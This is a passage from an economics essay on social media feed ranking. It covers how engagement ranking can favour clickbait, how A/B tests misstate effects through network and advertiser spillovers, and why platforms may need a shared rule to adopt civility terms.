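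In a simpler, invented version, two creators compete for 100 users and earn $1 for each one they reach. A careful post costs $45 to make, and every user will spend 10 seconds on it. A clickbait post costs $5 to make. Half of the users will spend 12 seconds on it, and the other half refuse to open it. When both creators make the same kind of post, they split the users who will open it.

| Ranking | Your post | Your profit if the rival's post is careful | Your profit if the rival's post is clickbait |
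|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | Careful | $5 | $5 |
| By engagement | Clickbait | $45 | $20 |
| By quality | Careful | $5 | $55 |
| By quality | Clickbait | −$5 | $20 |

Under engagement ranking, clickbait earns each creator more whatever the other does, so both choose it. Half of the 100 users then find nothing they want, and the other 50 watch for 12 seconds each, a total of 600 seconds. Under quality ranking, both creators make careful posts, and all 100 users watch for 10 seconds each, a total of 1,000 seconds.

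An A/B test would give the opposite result. Suppose one careful post and one clickbait post already exist when the platform runs the test. Engagement ranking shows each half of the users the post they will view longest, for a total of 1,100 seconds, while quality ranking produces 1,000. The test shows that ranking by quality reduces viewing by 9%, even though adopting it for everyone would raise viewing by two-thirds.

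The model shows that this reversal is possible, not that it is common. If careful posts took less effort to make, or more users tolerated clickbait, engagement ranking would do better than quality ranking. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that users can judge a post before opening it and that the platform can rank by quality, which real platforms can't observe directly. If a platform instead used a classifier that rewards courteous wording, creators might make the same attacks in polite language.

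They also prove that the best posts tend to use the most clickbait, because a creator can get away with more of it when the content behind it is good. They found the same pattern in Twitter data. A platform that penalizes clickbait may therefore demote some of its better posts, at least until creators adapt.

### People in a test affect one another

Suppose that a civility term reduces everyone's active time by 1% directly, and that each person also spends 0.3% less time for every 1% by which their friends' time falls, because there are fewer replies and photos to see. The total fall t then satisfies

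t = 1 + 0.3t

which gives t = 1.43%. A test on a few scattered users would find only the 1%, since their friends carry on as usual. The same multiplier would enlarge a gain.

Some evidence suggests such network effects are real. Goodman and colleagues cite research in which people valued other social apps more when TikTok was banned for everyone than when only they had to leave it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that Facebook shows fewer ads to people with many friends, which would make sense if losing those people also means losing some of their friends' time. Neither result shows how large the multiplier would be for a ranking change. People who saw less toxicity also posted less of it, so effects on tone can spread too.

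The same ranker also trains on data from both the treatment and control groups. If 1% of users see a more civil feed, almost all the training data comes from the other 99%, who see the old one. After a full launch, the ranker would train only on data from the new feed, and its predictions for civil posts would probably improve because it would have far more data on them.

Advertisers' budgets create another link between the groups. Suppose an advertiser will spend $1,000 on the platform whatever happens, normally half on each group. A new ranking reduces the number of ads in the treatment group by 3%, so the advertiser buys more ads in the control group instead. Spending ends up at about $492 in the treatment group and $508 in the control group, and the platform, comparing the groups, measures a 3% loss of revenue. If it launched the ranking for everyone, the advertiser would still spend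 $1,000 and pay about 3% more for each ad, so the true loss would be zero. Real advertisers would move some of that money elsewhere, so the true loss would be more than zero but less than the test measured.

### One platform or all of them?

When the toxicity-hiding extension reduced people's time on three sites, most of the lost time seems to have gone to other social media. In a hypothetical market where two platforms, A and B, each earn 100, a platform that adds a civility term alone loses 4, of which 3 goes to its rival. If both platforms add one, users can't switch to a less civil one, and each platform loses only 1. In each cell, A's revenue comes first.

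| | B adds no civility term | B adds a civility term |
|---|---|---|
| A adds no civility term | 100, 100 | 103, 96 |
| A adds a civility term | 96, 103 | 99, 99 |

Neither platform will act alone if it cares only about revenue. Suppose each company also values a more civil feed at 2, perhaps because it reduces the risk of lawsuits. Each would then prefer both acting (99 + 2 = 101) to neither acting (100), but would still do better by letting the other act alone. A rule that binds both solves this problem, which is presumably why Meta urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt the time limits for teenagers that it had accepted in its settlement.

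The counterargument is that a better feed attracts users and advertisers. Suppose that when only one of two platforms adds the societal-goal term, 5 units of revenue move to it from the other because users or advertisers prefer the cleaner site.

| | B adds no civility term | B adds a civility term |
|---|---|---|
| A adds no civility term | 100, 100 | 98, 101 |
| A adds a civility term | 101, 98 | 99, 99 |

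Each platform now gains by adding the term whatever the other does, so no rule is needed to make them add it. This incentive appears once the revenue that moves exceeds 4, the amount a platform would otherwise lose by acting alone. The collapse of X's advertising makes the second table somewhat plausible, and the toxicity experiment supports the first. No study has measured both movements at once.

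Rules would also do less than the first table suggests if people have many alternatives outside social media. Goodman and colleagues paid people to spend less time on Facebook and tracked their phone use. Of the time people gave up, 39% went to offline activities and only 6% to Instagram and Snapchat. Gaming apps gained more than any other kind of app. Katz and Allcott, who have no stake in the antitrust case, also found that only about 5% of the time people cut from Facebook went to Instagram. On these figures, a rule covering only Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat would do little to reduce each platform's losses.

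But those participants cut back because they were paid to, and had no complaint about the feed. Someone who misses political fights is more likely to look for them on another social network than in a puzzle game, so a ranking change could shift far more time to direct rivals than paying people to cut back does.

A common rule could also reduce the revenue loss by raising ad prices. When only one platform has fewer ads to sell, its price hardly rises because advertisers can buy from the others. If all platforms have fewer, advertisers must pay more or turn to television, search or elsewhere. In the earlier formula, η might fall from 10 to 2, and a 1% drop in ads would then reduce each platform's revenue by 0.5% instead of 0.9%.
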